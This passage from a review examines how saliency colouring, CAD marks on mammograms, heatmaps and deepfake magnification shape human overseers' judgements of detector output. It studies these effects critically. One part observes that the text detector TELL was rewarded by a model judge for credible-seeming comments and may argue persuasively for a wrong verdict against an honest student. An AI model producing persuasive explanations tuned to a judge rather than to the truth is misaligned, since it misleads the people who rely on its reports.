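The shade had by far the strongest effect on the ratings, as it should, but word length also mattered. Ratings rose with length up to about eight characters and then fell. Every character had the same width, so an eight-letter word had four times the coloured area of a two-letter word. The larger area could explain why ratings rose, but not why they fell for the longest words.

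Two further studies also found an effect of word length. In one, 25 German speakers rated words in sentences that a model was supposedly fact-checking, and their ratings levelled off at around 15 characters instead of falling. The other, with 60 people, used integrated gradients from a real sentiment model.

Schuff and colleagues plot the length bias as a curve on the internal scale of their statistical model, so its size in rating points is hard to state. In the first study, the test statistic was 4.2 for word length and 729 for shade, which indicates that the ratings followed shade much more clearly than length. The bias from capital letters is easier to express in rating points. In the German study, an initial capital added 0.41 on the internal scale, where neighbouring ratings are about 1.7 apart, or roughly a quarter of a rating point. Capitalising the whole word added about one point,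 though this estimate is very uncertain.

People also judged the shades relative to one another. They gave a word of the same shade a lower rating when it ranked lower among the words in its sentence. One participant gave "Absolutely" a 3 because it seemed to have the third-darkest of four shades. The same pink could therefore look more important in a pale sentence than beside a deep red word. The study with integrated gradients confirmed the effect of rank, but the German study did not.

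Ratings in the first study also drifted upwards over the 150 sentences, perhaps because people gave cautious ratings at first to leave room for more extreme cases. An overseer might read the same colour differently at the start and end of a long session.

People also mixed their own opinions into their ratings, which is more worrying for oversight. They rated strongly positive and strongly negative words higher than the shades justified. One participant gave a red full stop only a 3 because they were unsure why it would matter. But if a model does rely on a full stop, that is a fault an overseer needs to notice.

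### Neighbouring words

The colour of one word can also change how important the next one seems. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) studied this with 100 English-speaking online workers and 150 Wikipedia sentences. The workers again rated how important single words had been to a model, which this time was supposedly checking facts. The shades were random for 64 workers. For the other 36, they came from applying SHAP, which divides a model's output among the words, to a real language model.

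In the sentence "She left New York yesterday", the word "New" belongs to the same phrase as "York", while "yesterday" does not. In the experiment with random shades, a darker "New" would tend to make "York" seem more important, while a darker "yesterday" would make "York" seem less important by comparison.

Within a phrase, a word's rating moved toward the shade of its left neighbour, but only when the word itself had a medium shade. The right neighbour had no detectable effect, so a dark "York" would not change the rating of "New". Neighbours outside the phrase, on both sides, moved the rating away from their own shade. Jacovi and colleagues suggest that reading direction and phrases probably shape these effects.

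With SHAP values, by contrast, a neighbour on the right in the same phrase pulled the rating of a pale word towards its own shade but pushed the rating of a medium one away. The researchers suspect this is because the SHAP values of neighbouring words depend on one another. The SHAP group was also smaller, and some effects in the random-shade experiment only just reached statistical significance. In both experiments, neighbours affected ratings, and left and right neighbours had different effects, but a designer can't yet predict which way a particular neighbour will shift a rating.

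Jacovi and colleagues question whether these displays should colour individual words. Giving "New York" a single shade would stop the colour of one word from distorting how readers judge the other. But it would also hide cases where the model relied on "New" and ignored "York", which might be the fault an overseer is looking for.

### Bar charts and corrected colours

Schuff and colleagues tried two ways of reducing these biases, corrected colours and bar charts. Each of their 60 participants saw 50 sentences with ordinary colours, 50 with corrected colours and 50 with bars. The bar charts gave every word a bar of the same width, separate from the text, so long words no longer got more colour. The bars almost completely removed the effect of word length, which supports the idea that the coloured area had caused it. They did not remove the effect of a word's rank in its sentence, although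 the researchers had expected them to because the top and bottom of each bar's area mark fixed values of 1 and 0.

The other remedy adjusted the colours to cancel out the expected bias. The statistical model from the first study predicts how important a word will seem, u(s, x), from its attribution value s and its context x, which includes its length and the length of its sentence. The predicted bias is

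b = u(s, x) − u(s, x_ref),

where x_ref is a neutral reference context. The software makes a word paler if b is positive and darker if b is negative. It goes through the sentence repeatedly, because changing one word's shade alters the ranks of the others.

In the statistical model's own predictions, the correction removed 94.9% of the bias in "Great people!" With real readers, it removed the upward drift over the course of the experiment but replaced the word-length bias with a different one, which the researchers describe as equally distorting. This may be because the correction relied on extrapolation. The reference context had a word length of 24.6 characters, but the model was fitted only to words shorter than 20 characters.

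Corrected colours can also give two words with the same attribution value different shades, so an overseer who carefully compared the words with a legend would misread their values. Bars avoid this problem, but they take up space, and the reader has to look back and forth between the words and the chart.

People may not like bars, either. *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (2025) compared ways of displaying attention weights on medical documents. These weights are numbers inside a language model that some designers treat as a guide to importance. People read bar length more accurately than other formats, but for systematic reviews participants gave it an average helpfulness rating of 1.75, compared with 2.58 for background colour. They also reported more effort with bars (56.5 against 42.4 on a standard workload questionnaire) and more frustration (49.4 against 30.3). Bars may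 have been rated worse because they interrupt reading, but the study doesn't establish that. The ratings also measure people's impressions rather than the quality of their decisions.

A sensible compromise might be to colour the text by default and show bars when the overseer asks to compare particular words. That would keep most of the document readable while giving an accurate view of the few disputed words.

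## How marks on an image change where people search

A mark on an image affects where the overseer looks, so it changes the evidence they gather themselves. The calculations for an ideal overseer assumed that the detector's output leaves this evidence unchanged. For the overseer with a d' of 2 and the detector with a d' of 3, the best possible team d' was 3.61. If a mark made the overseer search less thoroughly and their own d' fell to 1.5, the best possible team d' would fall to 3.35. This drop is about three-quarters as large as the loss from showing a flag instead of the full score.

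### How a mark can hide a target

Suppose a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, contains a small cancer near the chest wall, but the software has drawn a red box around harmless tissue near the nipple. The box stands out from the grey tissue, so the radiologist looks there first. After deciding that the tissue is harmless, they may search the rest of the breast less thoroughly than they would have without the box, and stop before they reach the cancer.

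People can easily leave gaps like this without noticing, because they remember poorly where they have already looked. *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful* describes evidence that people often look at the same items repeatedly before they find even a simple target.

A reader can also look straight at the cancer and judge it harmless. Eye tracking helps to distinguish this error from a search error, in which the reader never looks near the cancer. A more systematic search would prevent only search errors.

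Marks may cause errors of both search and judgement. Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) found that people were more likely to misidentify a mass when it lay outside the mark. In one experiment in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (Kunar and Watson, 2023), participants first reported whether a mammogram contained a mass and then whether the mass was cancerous or benign. They called cancers benign more often when the box was somewhere else on the image. Since they had already reported a mass, this looks like an error of judgement rather than search. But they never had to point to the mass, so some may have been judging a different patch of tissue. The same laboratory has also not found the effect in every experiment.

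### Computer-aided detection in mammography

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious regions of an image for a person to inspect. Its best-studied use is in mammography. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, Kunar (2022) cites an estimate that CAD costs over $400 million a year, along with several studies that found it did little to improve cancer detection in practice.

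Fewer than 1% of screening mammograms show a cancer, and people miss more targets when few images contain one. In a laboratory experiment that Kunar describes, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did. When targets are rare, people stop searching sooner and require more evidence before they report one. Testing the software on a set of images in which cancer is common can therefore be misleading about how it will work in a clinic.

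Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012), in *When and why might a Computer Aided Detection (CAD) system interfere with visual search?*, tracked the eyes of 47 people without medical training as they searched images for a target. A red circle sometimes marked the target and sometimes a harmless item. People more often missed a target elsewhere in the image when the circle marked a harmless item, according to the summary by Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024) in *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*. People also looked at less of the image when there were marks, but they did not answer measurably faster. The experiment is therefore better evidence that marks narrow a search than that they shorten it.

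### Marks at once, after a first look or on request

Showing a mark later might help if the trouble starts when the mark catches the eye. Kunar tested this with two groups of 20 students at the University of Warwick, none of whom had been trained to read mammograms before the study. Each student judged 1,000 mammograms in each of two display modes, and 100 of the 1,000 contained a cancer that Kunar had pasted in from one of four real cases. The simulated software drew a red box around 60 of the 100 cancers, put the box in the wrong place for 20 and drew no box for the other 20. It also drew a box on a quarter of the normal mammograms.

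| Experiment | When the box appeared | Cancers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | From the start | 26% | 30% |
| 1 | On request, after a first answer | 32% | 17% |
| 2 | From the start | 29% | No significant difference |
| 2 | Always, after a first answer | 21% | No significant difference |

In the on-request mode, students asked to see the software's result for only 34% of the mammograms. They did not ask significantly more often when there was a cancer, so they seem to have been poor at knowing when they needed help. Their infrequent requests explain much of the study's result, since the software's boxes could not help them find cancers or cause false alarms unless they asked to see them.

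Always showing the box after a first answer gave the fewest misses, and Kunar recommends this as the default for all clinics. The advantage came from cancers that the software had marked in the wrong place. When the box was correct, students missed more cancers if it appeared after their first answer (11%) than if it was there from the start (6%), perhaps because they were reluctant to change an answer.

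The best time to show the box therefore depends on how good the software is. Kunar's software correctly marked 60% of cancers. If the students' miss rates for each type of image stayed the same, showing the box second would stop being better once the software correctly marked about 75% to 85% of cancers. This is a range because it is unclear whether the overall miss rates give equal weight to each of the three types of cancer image or to each image.

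Why the delay helped is also unclear. Students averaged 1.25 seconds on their first answer and only 0.52 seconds on their second, so they did not search the image again. Kunar suggests that they trusted the box to have found something they had missed. If so, some of them said "cancer" because of a box around healthy tissue, and the experiment counted this as a detection because students did not have to show where the cancer was. But the same habit should have produced extra false alarms on normal mammograms with a box, and it did not. A simpler explanation is that students had found these cancers on the first look, before a box could distract them. Overall sensitivity (d') did not differ between the two modes, which is hard to reconcile with fewer misses and no more false alarms, and Kunar calls the pattern puzzling.

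Two earlier studies had more favourable results for marks shown on request. Kunar reports that Hupse and colleagues (2013) compared automatic prompts with an interactive system for mammogram readers, and found the interactive system more effective for detecting masses. Their readers also made limited use of the interactive system. Kunar objects that cancers were common in their test set and that some mammograms appeared more than once, which can make searching easier, although her own experiments used the same four cancers throughout. In a 2020 study by Drew and colleagues, people searching for letters clicked on an area to get the software's opinion of it. This reduced the harm from wrong marks compared with having no software, but the researchers did not compare it directly with automatic marks. They also awarded points for good results, which may have encouraged people to ask for the software's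 opinion.

Showing marks only on request suits overseers who know when to doubt themselves. When other overseers miss a cancer, they will often be confident that they haven't, so they won't request the marks that could reveal it.

### Does a compulsory first look make readers careless?

According to Kunar, who cites a 2005 review, the US Food and Drug Administration requires readers to view a mammogram without the software's marks before they see it with them. Du-Crow and colleagues (2019) argued that this rule could backfire, because readers may rely on the software to catch whatever they miss. Their eye-tracking data supported this concern, as people covered less of the image on the first look when marks would follow than when they had no software.

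Kunar replies that her students found more cancers when the marks came second. But she compared only two ways of showing marks and had no group that worked without them, so her result doesn't show whether readers who see the marks second search as carefully as they would alone. They could search less carefully and still do better than readers who see the marks at once.

Some of her data fit the objection. She excluded one student from the first experiment who answered 82.5% of the on-request images in under a fifth of a second, too fast to have searched them. So many answers were this fast that she encouraged the students in the second experiment to take their time. A clinic that requires a first look could have the same problem if the software only records that someone pressed a key. Asking readers to mark any suspicious areas before the software's marks appear would make the first look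 harder to skip, though none of these experiments tested that.

### Reliable marks and early stopping

Moher and colleagues tested whether the harm from a wrong mark depends on how reliable the marks usually are. They had 163 people, nearly all recruited online, search for a T among L-shaped letters on a background that resembled breast tissue. A third of the images contained a T. One group saw no marks. The other two groups saw a red circle on every image with a T, and the circle surrounded the T in 25% of those images for one group and 75% for the other. Both groups also saw a circle on half the images without a T.

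| How often the circle was on the T | T found, circle on it | T found, circle elsewhere | Time to answer, circle but no T |
|---|---|---|---|
| No circles | 63% (no circle) | 63% (no circle) | 4.4 seconds |
| 25% | 84% | 62% | 4.5 seconds |
| 75% | 89% | 42% | 3.3 seconds |

People who saw the reliable circles did better overall, with an average d' of 2.87 against 2.12 for people without circles. But when the reliable aid put a circle in the wrong place, people found only 42% of the targets, while a wrong circle from the unreliable aid did no detectable harm.

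The answer times suggest that people with the reliable aid stopped searching early, mostly out of general habit. They took about 3.5 seconds even on images without a circle, compared with 4.4 seconds for the group that never saw circles. A circle in the wrong place shortened their search by only another quarter of a second.

Some of this early stopping was reasonable. Out of 300 images, 100 contained a T and another 100 had a circle but no T. With the reliable aid, the circle was wrong on 125 images, of which 25 had a T somewhere else, or 20%. With the unreliable aid it was wrong on 175, of which 75 had a T, or 43%. Someone who had just dismissed the circled letter therefore had less reason to keep looking if the aid was reliable. Participants had a rough sense of this, since they put the chances at 23% and 37%. (Moher and colleagues give the correct answers as 12.5% and 37.5%, but those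 are shares of all images with circles, including those where the circle was right.)

A one-in-five chance would still justify a full search if the target were a cancer. The result also complicates the case for better detectors. In the dot experiments, people gave a good detector too little weight, but they had only one pattern to look at. When people have to search, a better detector makes fewer mistakes, but they may also become less likely to catch each one.

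The circle's colour alone can't explain these results, because both groups saw the same red circles. But in an earlier experiment by Moher, a brightly coloured item that was never the target made people stop searching early. Moher and colleagues think that attention drawn by a bright object and a learned reliance on the aid may both contribute. Every image with a T in their experiment also had a circle, so the experiment tested misplaced marks but not missing ones.

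### Warning people that marks can be wrong

Telling people how an aid fails is easier than redesigning it. Kunar and Watson tested warnings in three experiments, each with 40 people who again had no medical training. In the first, half the participants read that the boxes greatly help people find cancers, and the other half read that the boxes were likely to make them miss a cancer if used incorrectly. This mild warning made no detectable difference to misses or false alarms.

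The second experiment used a much blunter warning, which told participants that the boxes were often incorrect and to ignore them. The comparison group was asked to use the boxes. Half the mammograms contained a cancer. The warned group missed fewer cancers when the box was in the wrong place and raised fewer false alarms when it was on a normal mammogram. They were not detectably worse at finding cancers that the box surrounded. But when Kunar and Watson reduced the share of mammograms with a cancer to 10%, which is closer to real screening, the warning reduced false alarms but not misses.

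These results are limited evidence that warnings work. No group received neutral instructions, so the difference may partly come from encouraging the other group to rely on the boxes. The strong warning also both described the aid's errors and told people to ignore it, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. In the second experiment, the evidence that the warning reduced misses was weak, because the data were only about twice as likely if the warning worked as if it did nothing.

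Even participants told to ignore the boxes did worse when a box was wrong, so they had not managed to ignore them. The instruction is also impractical, because hospitals buy the software for readers to use. A more practical warning might describe the kinds of cancer the software tends to miss, so that readers know what to look for in unmarked areas.

Another option is to remove the mark and show only a yes-or-no message for the whole image. This avoids drawing the eye to one spot, but the reader no longer learns where the software found something. *The message matters* found that changes to such messages affect how well people detect rare cancers, so this format would also need testing.

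### From students to radiologists

The main argument for applying these results to radiologists is that experts and beginners search with the same visual system, which Wolfe, Evans and colleagues (2016) call the human "search engine" in *How do radiologists use the human search engine?* Some direct support comes from work by Evans and colleagues that Kunar describes, in which trained readers missed a cancer 30% of the time when researchers slipped one into their ordinary caseload. Kunar and Watson also cite a study by Zheng and colleagues in which eight radiologists found fewer abnormalities in unmarked areas.

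But students who spend about a second on each image, looking for one of four cancers they have already seen, are doing a much easier task than professional readers, and doing it less carefully. In a recent study, professional readers took a median of 25 seconds per case even when there were no marks to check. Hupse and colleagues found that more experienced readers relied less on the prompts. But experience offers only limited protection. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), reported by Inside Precision Medicine, radiologists saw a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system, on the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% when the suggestion was right to 45.5% when it was wrong. The suggestions were verdicts rather than marks, so the experiment shows that experts can be misled, but not that they searched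 less.

The study with the 25-second readings is the closest test of marks from a current system. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 10 readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. In 2024 and 2025 the readers examined 60 mammograms without help. Six weeks later they examined the same mammograms with a commercial program from Lunit, which marked any region that it scored at 10 or more out of 100. The researchers deliberately included many cases that the program had got wrong. For the 14 cancers that the program had missed, the readers' median hit rate fell from 71% without the program to 39% with it.

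On those 14 cases, the readers' eyes moved almost as much as before, making 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze on one spot) per second, down from 0.47. This 6% drop seems too small to explain the loss of nearly half their detections, so many of the errors were probably errors of judgement, in which readers took a missing mark as reassurance. The fixation rate can't confirm this, because it covers the whole image and doesn't show whether readers looked at the cancer.

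On 14 normal mammograms that the program falsely marked, however, the median share that readers correctly passed as normal rose from 21% without the program to 39% with it. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, AuntMinnie's report on the full paper, describes one such case with marks scored at 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the 10 readers had reported a suspicious area on their own, but only two did so with the program, perhaps because its low scores reassured them. Readers thus became less likely to report a cancer in the second round, whether or not there was one. They may have required stronger evidence before reporting one, either because of the program or because they were reading the cases a second time.

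Other eye-tracking studies suggest that marks can make radiologists search more. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026), three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays with and without simulated AI boxes. When a box correctly marked a nodule or mass, the radiologists looked at it 1.3 seconds sooner, but then spent 4.9 seconds longer on the X-ray and covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs. AuntMinnieEurope's *CTC CAD boosts readers' attention* (2015) also reports that marks on colon scans drew readers to polyps sooner but lengthened the reading.

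The order of the readings may explain part of the conflict. Matsumoto's radiologists always had the boxes in their first session, whereas Taib's readers always had the marks in their second. If people are more thorough the first time they read a set of images, marks will appear to increase searching in Matsumoto's study and reduce it in Taib's.

Averages can also hide large differences between people. Matsumoto and colleagues included 12 X-rays that had a lesion but no box. One radiologist identified 8 of them correctly without the aid and only 2 with it, while the other two did slightly better with it. That radiologist was the fastest reader and agreed with the boxes most often. Twelve X-rays are too few to measure anyone's reliance on an aid precisely, but a hospital could run the same check on its own staff with more X-rays.

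Searching less of an image can be efficient when the program points to the right places, but harmful when it misses a cancer. Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, compared 12 breast radiologists with and without Transpara, another commercial program, on 150 mammograms. With the program, the radiologists spent longer looking at lesions and covered less of the rest of the breast. Hall (2025) reports that their AUC, a measure of how well their ratings separated cancers from normal cases at every threshold, rose by 4%, with no difference in hit rate, specificity or reading time.

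There is reasonably good evidence that experts miss more of the cancers an aid leaves unmarked, but the evidence on when to show them the marks still comes mostly from studies of students. According to a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, Gommers and colleagues are running further reader studies to compare showing AI information as soon as a case opens with showing it only when radiologists request it.

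## Whether highlighting helps people spot fakes and deception

A trained reader knows how to judge the tissue marked on a mammogram, but someone deciding whether a photograph of a face is real or computer-generated may look straight at a flawed ear and see nothing wrong with it. In the experiments below, people judged the item itself (a face, a video, a review or an essay), with the detector's output only as an aid.

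### Verdicts and heatmaps on synthetic faces

Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues (2023), in *The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces*, compared written verdicts with heatmaps in a study of 1,560 people recruited online. In the main experiment, 1,260 of them judged 36 faces each, the first 18 without help and the rest with one of three displays. Some saw the AI's verdict, "synthetic" or "authentic", in a sentence above the face. Some saw a heatmap made from class activation maps, which mark the regions a network responded to most. The others saw both. Each set of 18 contained six real photographs and two faces from each of six generators. Participants had to spend at least ten seconds on each face and draw around the parts that persuaded them, and they were never told whether they were right.

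Without help, people classified about 56% of the faces correctly. Accuracy stayed at about 56% when they saw the heatmap, with or without the AI's verdict. With the verdict alone, it rose to 59%, or 61% when the verdict came from the better of two detectors. People agreed with the verdict more often when they also saw the heatmap, but they were no more accurate. Boyd and colleagues suggest that seeing which areas the AI had used made people more confident in verdicts that were often wrong.

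The detectors' poor accuracy limits what the experiment can show about displays. One was right about 50% of the time and the other about 60%, so even a perfect display would have had little to convey. The researchers also compared each group only with its own unaided answers. The improvement was statistically significant for the verdict alone (p = 0.011) but not for the heatmap alone (p = 0.315) or for both together (p = 0.369). They report no direct test of one display against another, so some of the three-point gap could be chance.

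The fake faces are also dated, because all six generators were generative adversarial networks, which diffusion models have since largely replaced. The generators varied widely in quality. Participants caught 94% of the faces from the oldest, ProGAN, but only 25% of those from StyleGAN2. They judged StyleGAN2's faces to be real more often than they did the real photographs.

### Where the model looked and what is wrong there

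A heatmap may show red over a woman's left ear because her earring doesn't match the one on the right, because her hair merges into her skin, or because the network picked up a pattern in the pixels that nobody can see. The map looks the same in each case, so the viewer has to find the fault without knowing what kind it is. People who saw only the heatmap also didn't know the verdict, so they couldn't tell whether red marked the part that made the face look fake or the part that made it look genuine.

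The display format may have made things worse. Boyd and colleagues had ten versions of each detector, and their software faded from one version's map to the next over ten seconds, so the colours kept shifting across the face people were trying to inspect.

The better detector had learned partly from regions that people had marked as important. Its maps matched the participants' own drawings more closely than the other detector's, but they still didn't help. This may be because the maps mostly highlighted the eyes, nose and mouth, where participants were already looking. When participants were right, their drawings focused slightly less on these features.

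Boyd and colleagues offer a different explanation, that people are good at recognising faces and can detect odd features without an AI's help. This is hard to reconcile with a detection rate of 25% for StyleGAN2.

### Telling people how accurate the detector is

The researchers then tested whether people would make better use of a more accurate AI. They had no such detector, so they generated labels that were right 90% of the time and told participants the labels came from an AI. They also varied what they told people about the AI's accuracy. The new groups had about 50 people each and saw only verdicts.

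| Verdicts | People told nothing | Told "60%" | Told "90%" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% correct | 60.4% | 59.6% | 60.8% |
| 90% correct | 63.2% | 62.4% | 65.2% |

The percentages in the table are the participants' own accuracy. Participants shown the 90% accurate verdicts could have scored 90% by copying them, but even the group that knew how accurate the verdicts were scored about 25 points lower.

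There is only weak evidence for Boyd and colleagues' conclusion that telling people an AI's accuracy improves their performance. With the 90% verdicts, telling people the true accuracy added 1.9 points, but groups this small could easily differ by that much by chance (the 95% interval runs from about −2.7 to 6.5). With the 60% verdicts, people told the true accuracy did slightly worse than people told nothing about it.

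Even the 1.9 points may not reflect better judgement. People who knew the verdicts were 90% accurate caught more fakes than the comparison group (64.7% against 58.2%) but also called more real faces fake (33.9% against 26.8%). These averages give a d', a measure of how well people tell fake from real, of about 0.8 in both groups. The groups differed in their response criterion, meaning how readily they answered "fake". Two-thirds of the faces were fake, so answering "fake" more often raises the score, and someone who called every face fake would have scored 67%, more than any group in the study.

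The paper also concludes that people can sense an AI's accuracy without being told, because they agreed with the 90% verdicts on 62.8% of faces and with a set of deliberately bad, 10%-accurate verdicts on only 47.6%. But people who paid no attention to the verdicts would also agree more often with the accurate ones, since both would sometimes be right about the same face. For someone who is right 56.5% of the time, and whose errors are unrelated to the AI's, the expected agreement is

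0.565 × 0.9 + 0.435 × 0.1 = 55.2%

with the good verdicts and 44.8% with the bad ones. That accounts for 10.4 of the 15.2 points between the groups.

The same arithmetic may help explain why people used a good detector so little. A person this close to guessing would disagree with a 90%-accurate detector on about 8 faces out of 18, and with a 60%-accurate one on about 9. Without feedback, the two detectors are nearly impossible to tell apart, and both look unreliable. An organisation can't expect overseers who are bad at a task to discover that their detector is good at it, so it has to give them evidence, and a single sentence above the picture may not be enough. In Bartlett and McCarley's dot experiments, people knew their aid's accuracy and got feedback, but they still did worse than the aid alone.

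### Magnifying the flaws

A display can change the evidence itself so that people can see it, whereas a heatmap only colours the area around it. *Deepfake Caricatures* (Fosco, Josephs and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to do this for deepfakes, which here are videos where software has altered a person's face. A model first predicts where a video contains artifacts, the small visible errors the software leaves behind. It learns this partly from places where people have noticed artifacts. The program then exaggerates the motion in those places, so that a barely visible wobble along the jaw becomes a ripple across the face.

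In *Effects of Browsing Conditions and Visual Alert Design*, Josephs, Fosco and Oliva (2024) tested these distorted videos on 913 Americans recruited online, in ten groups of roughly 90. The clips came from a 2019 collection, and each was a silent 12-second video of one face. The researchers had removed the most obvious fakes and those they could not tell from real videos. Five groups saw ordinary deepfakes mixed with real videos, and the other five saw the same mixture with every deepfake distorted. Participants learned after each clip whether they were right.

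| Viewing condition | Fakes caught, ordinary | Fakes caught, magnified |
|---|---|---|
| Half the videos fake, no time limit | 73.3% | 95.1% |
| Only 20% of the videos fake | 54.8% | 94.9% |
| Two-second clips | 65.3% | 94.4% |
| Counting digits at the same time | 67.4% | 92.6% |
| Heavily compressed video | 65.5% | 93.2% |

The first column shows that unaided detection is fragile. When fakes were rare, people caught fewer of them because they demanded stronger evidence, but their sensitivity did not change measurably. Compression lowered sensitivity without significantly changing how much evidence people demanded. Magnification almost eliminated the differences between conditions.

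These are by far the largest gains from any display in this section, but the comparison favors magnification. The researchers distorted every fake and no real video, so a rippling face was equivalent to a flag from a detector that never made a mistake. Feedback after each clip would quickly have taught people that rippling meant fake, and they could then have scored 95% without looking at any artifacts.

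A second experiment, with 298 people, compared magnification with a written verdict. Participants rated each video on a slider from "100% confident REAL" to "100% confident FAKE", saw the simulated detector's answer, which was always correct, and could then move the slider. One group read a sentence saying whether the model classified the video as real or fake. The other watched the video again, distorted if it was fake. Participants were equally accurate with either display on easy fakes, but more accurate with magnification on medium and hard ones. People who saw the distortion changed their ratings more often, though not by larger amounts.

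This is better evidence that the form of the display matters, because both groups had the same perfect detector. Even so, people with magnification ended up classifying only 64.4% of the fakes correctly. Part of the drop from 95% must come from the selection of videos, which left out the easiest fakes. People had also committed to an answer before they saw the distortion, and those who were more confident at first changed their answers less often, regardless of their accuracy. Feedback may also have mattered. The published paper says participants in this experiment received none, but the earlier preprint, *Artifact magnification on deepfake videos increases human detection and subjective confidence* (2023), says they did.

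Neither experiment shows what happens when the detector is wrong. If it mistook a politician's real speech for a fake, the display would make a genuine face ripple, and viewers might believe they had seen for themselves that the video was fake. The preprint raises the possibility that people could use convincing indicators like this one to undermine trust in real videos. Josephs and colleagues also worry that viewers who get used to dramatic distortions will stop noticing the subtle flaws in unmarked fakes.

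### Highlighted words and written reasons

GLTR, an early display for text released by Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush in 2019, also made hidden evidence visible. It runs a passage through a language model and colours each word by how highly the model ranked it as the next word. Programs of that period tended to choose predictable words, so their text came out mostly in one colour, while human writing contained more unlikely words. The colours represent predictability rather than attribution values, and the reader decides what to make of them. But predictable text isn't always machine-written. In 2023, several news outlets reported that detectors had flagged the US Constitution as AI-generated, and a language model that has memorised a famous text will rank almost every word of it highly.

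Lai and Tan (2019) tested a wider range of displays on deceptive hotel reviews, which people had written about stays that never happened. The displays ranged from highlights alone, marking words that had influenced a model, to the model's verdict with a statement of its accuracy. Highlights alone helped only slightly. The verdict helped much more, and adding a statement that the model was highly accurate helped further. Boyd and colleagues found the same order, and here the model was strong, so a weak detector can't be the only reason that highlights do little. Josephs and colleagues count this among the studies in which people working with a good model still fell well short of what was possible.

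If a display colours "luxury" in a hotel review, the reader has to guess why the word is suspicious, just as with a red patch on a face. *Show, Don't TELL* (Creo and Ranganath, 2026) addresses this with a detector that writes out its reasons. The system, TELL, is a language model that copies the text, marks passages as signs of AI or human writing, and attaches an explanation and a score to each. In one example, TELL points out a contradiction in a technical description of a file-sharing system that uses "two servers", one of which acts as both the server and the client. A teacher could check this comment against the text and ask the student about it, which isn't possible with "95% AI".

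TELL detected AI text slightly better than the 15 open systems it was compared with. On 5,000 texts, half of them AI-written, it caught 63.8% of the AI texts at a threshold that falsely flagged 1% of the human ones.

Creo and Ranganath asked five language models to compare TELL's comments on 200 documents with comments that five human experts had already written on them. The criteria included how concrete, plausible and checkable each comment was. TELL won 72.3% of the comparisons. No human judged TELL's comments, which they attribute to a lack of money, and they did not measure whether readers became better at telling AI text from human text.

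The win rate is weak evidence that they would. During training, another language model rated how credible TELL's comments were and TELL was rewarded for high ratings, so it had been trained to write comments that this kind of judge prefers. Its comments were also about a quarter longer than the experts'. A credible comment can also support the wrong answer. By design, TELL was penalised only slightly for good evidence that pointed away from the truth, because human writing can contain machine-like passages and vice versa. That seems a sensible way to avoid one-sided explanations, but a reader may find a detailed, well-argued case against an honest student harder to dismiss than a number. An experiment could settle this by giving one group of teachers TELL's verdict alone and another the verdict with its reasons, and including enough wrong verdicts to measure the harm.

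### How well people detect fakes on their own

How much a display can help depends partly on how well people spot current fakes without it. They seem to be better at spotting fake still images than the older studies suggest. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested 524 people online with faces from five generators. Each person saw real photographs and fakes from just one generator. The table gives their accuracy on single faces before any training (guessing would score 50%), averaged over both of the study's training groups. It also shows how often annotators found three kinds of flaw in 100 images from each generator.

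| Generator | Unaided accuracy | Mismatched earrings | Hair fused with skin | Overly perfect look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 (2020) | 57% | Over 50% | 20–50% | None |
| StyleGAN3 (2021) | 65% | Over 50% | Over 50% | None |
| GRAM-HD (2023) | 72% | Over 50% | 20–50% | None |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 (2024) | 89% | 20–50% | 20–50% | Over 50% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 78% | None | 1–20% | Over 50% |

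(The earring column counts only images in which the person wore earrings.)

People found images from the two newest generators easiest to detect, even though GPT-5's images had the fewest local mistakes. Guo and colleagues think people recognised these fakes by their polished, idealised look. The result may owe as much to the test's design as to the generators. The real faces came from Flickr, a photo-sharing site, while the researchers made the newer fakes with prompts that described portraits and did not retouch them. A fraudster who wanted a believable profile picture could instead ask for a badly lit snapshot.

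The training results suggest that people need to know what to look for. One group watched a general video about flaws in fake faces, and another watched a video about the generator they would be tested on. Both groups also did practice questions with explanations. For single GPT-5 faces, accuracy barely changed after the general training (75.1% to 75.7%) but rose from 82.0% to 93.9% after the generator-specific training. For Stable Diffusion, accuracy fell from 88.0% to 81.2% after the general training, perhaps because people looked for flaws that those images didn't have. There was no untrained group, so some of the gains could come from practice, but practice can't easily explain why only one kind of training worked. Five months later, accuracy among 342 of the participants had not fallen significantly.

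The evidence on video is older, even in recent papers. In *DREAM* (2025), a study of how realistic deepfake videos look, the average viewer was fooled by fewer than 10% of them, but viewers counted as fooled only if they gave a video a realism score of 5 points. *Is Seeing Believing?* (Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues, 2026), which used fakes and participants from 2023, found that deepfake artifacts made an educational video less credible. It measured how far people believed the video, not how well they detected fakes. Neither result gives a detection rate for the video generators of 2026.

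### What is left to point at

Highlighting flaws helps only when an image has flaws that people can recognise. A heatmap works well for mismatched earrings, because a viewer who looks at them can see the problem. Annotators found no mismatched earrings, malformed teeth or distorted glasses in GPT-5's images. The main remaining sign was an overall style, which a box or red patch can't isolate because it belongs to the whole picture. A side-by-side comparison might reveal it better. Guo and colleagues found that people did better for four of the five generators when they saw a real face next to the fake one, though this was partly because knowing that exactly one was real made the task easier.

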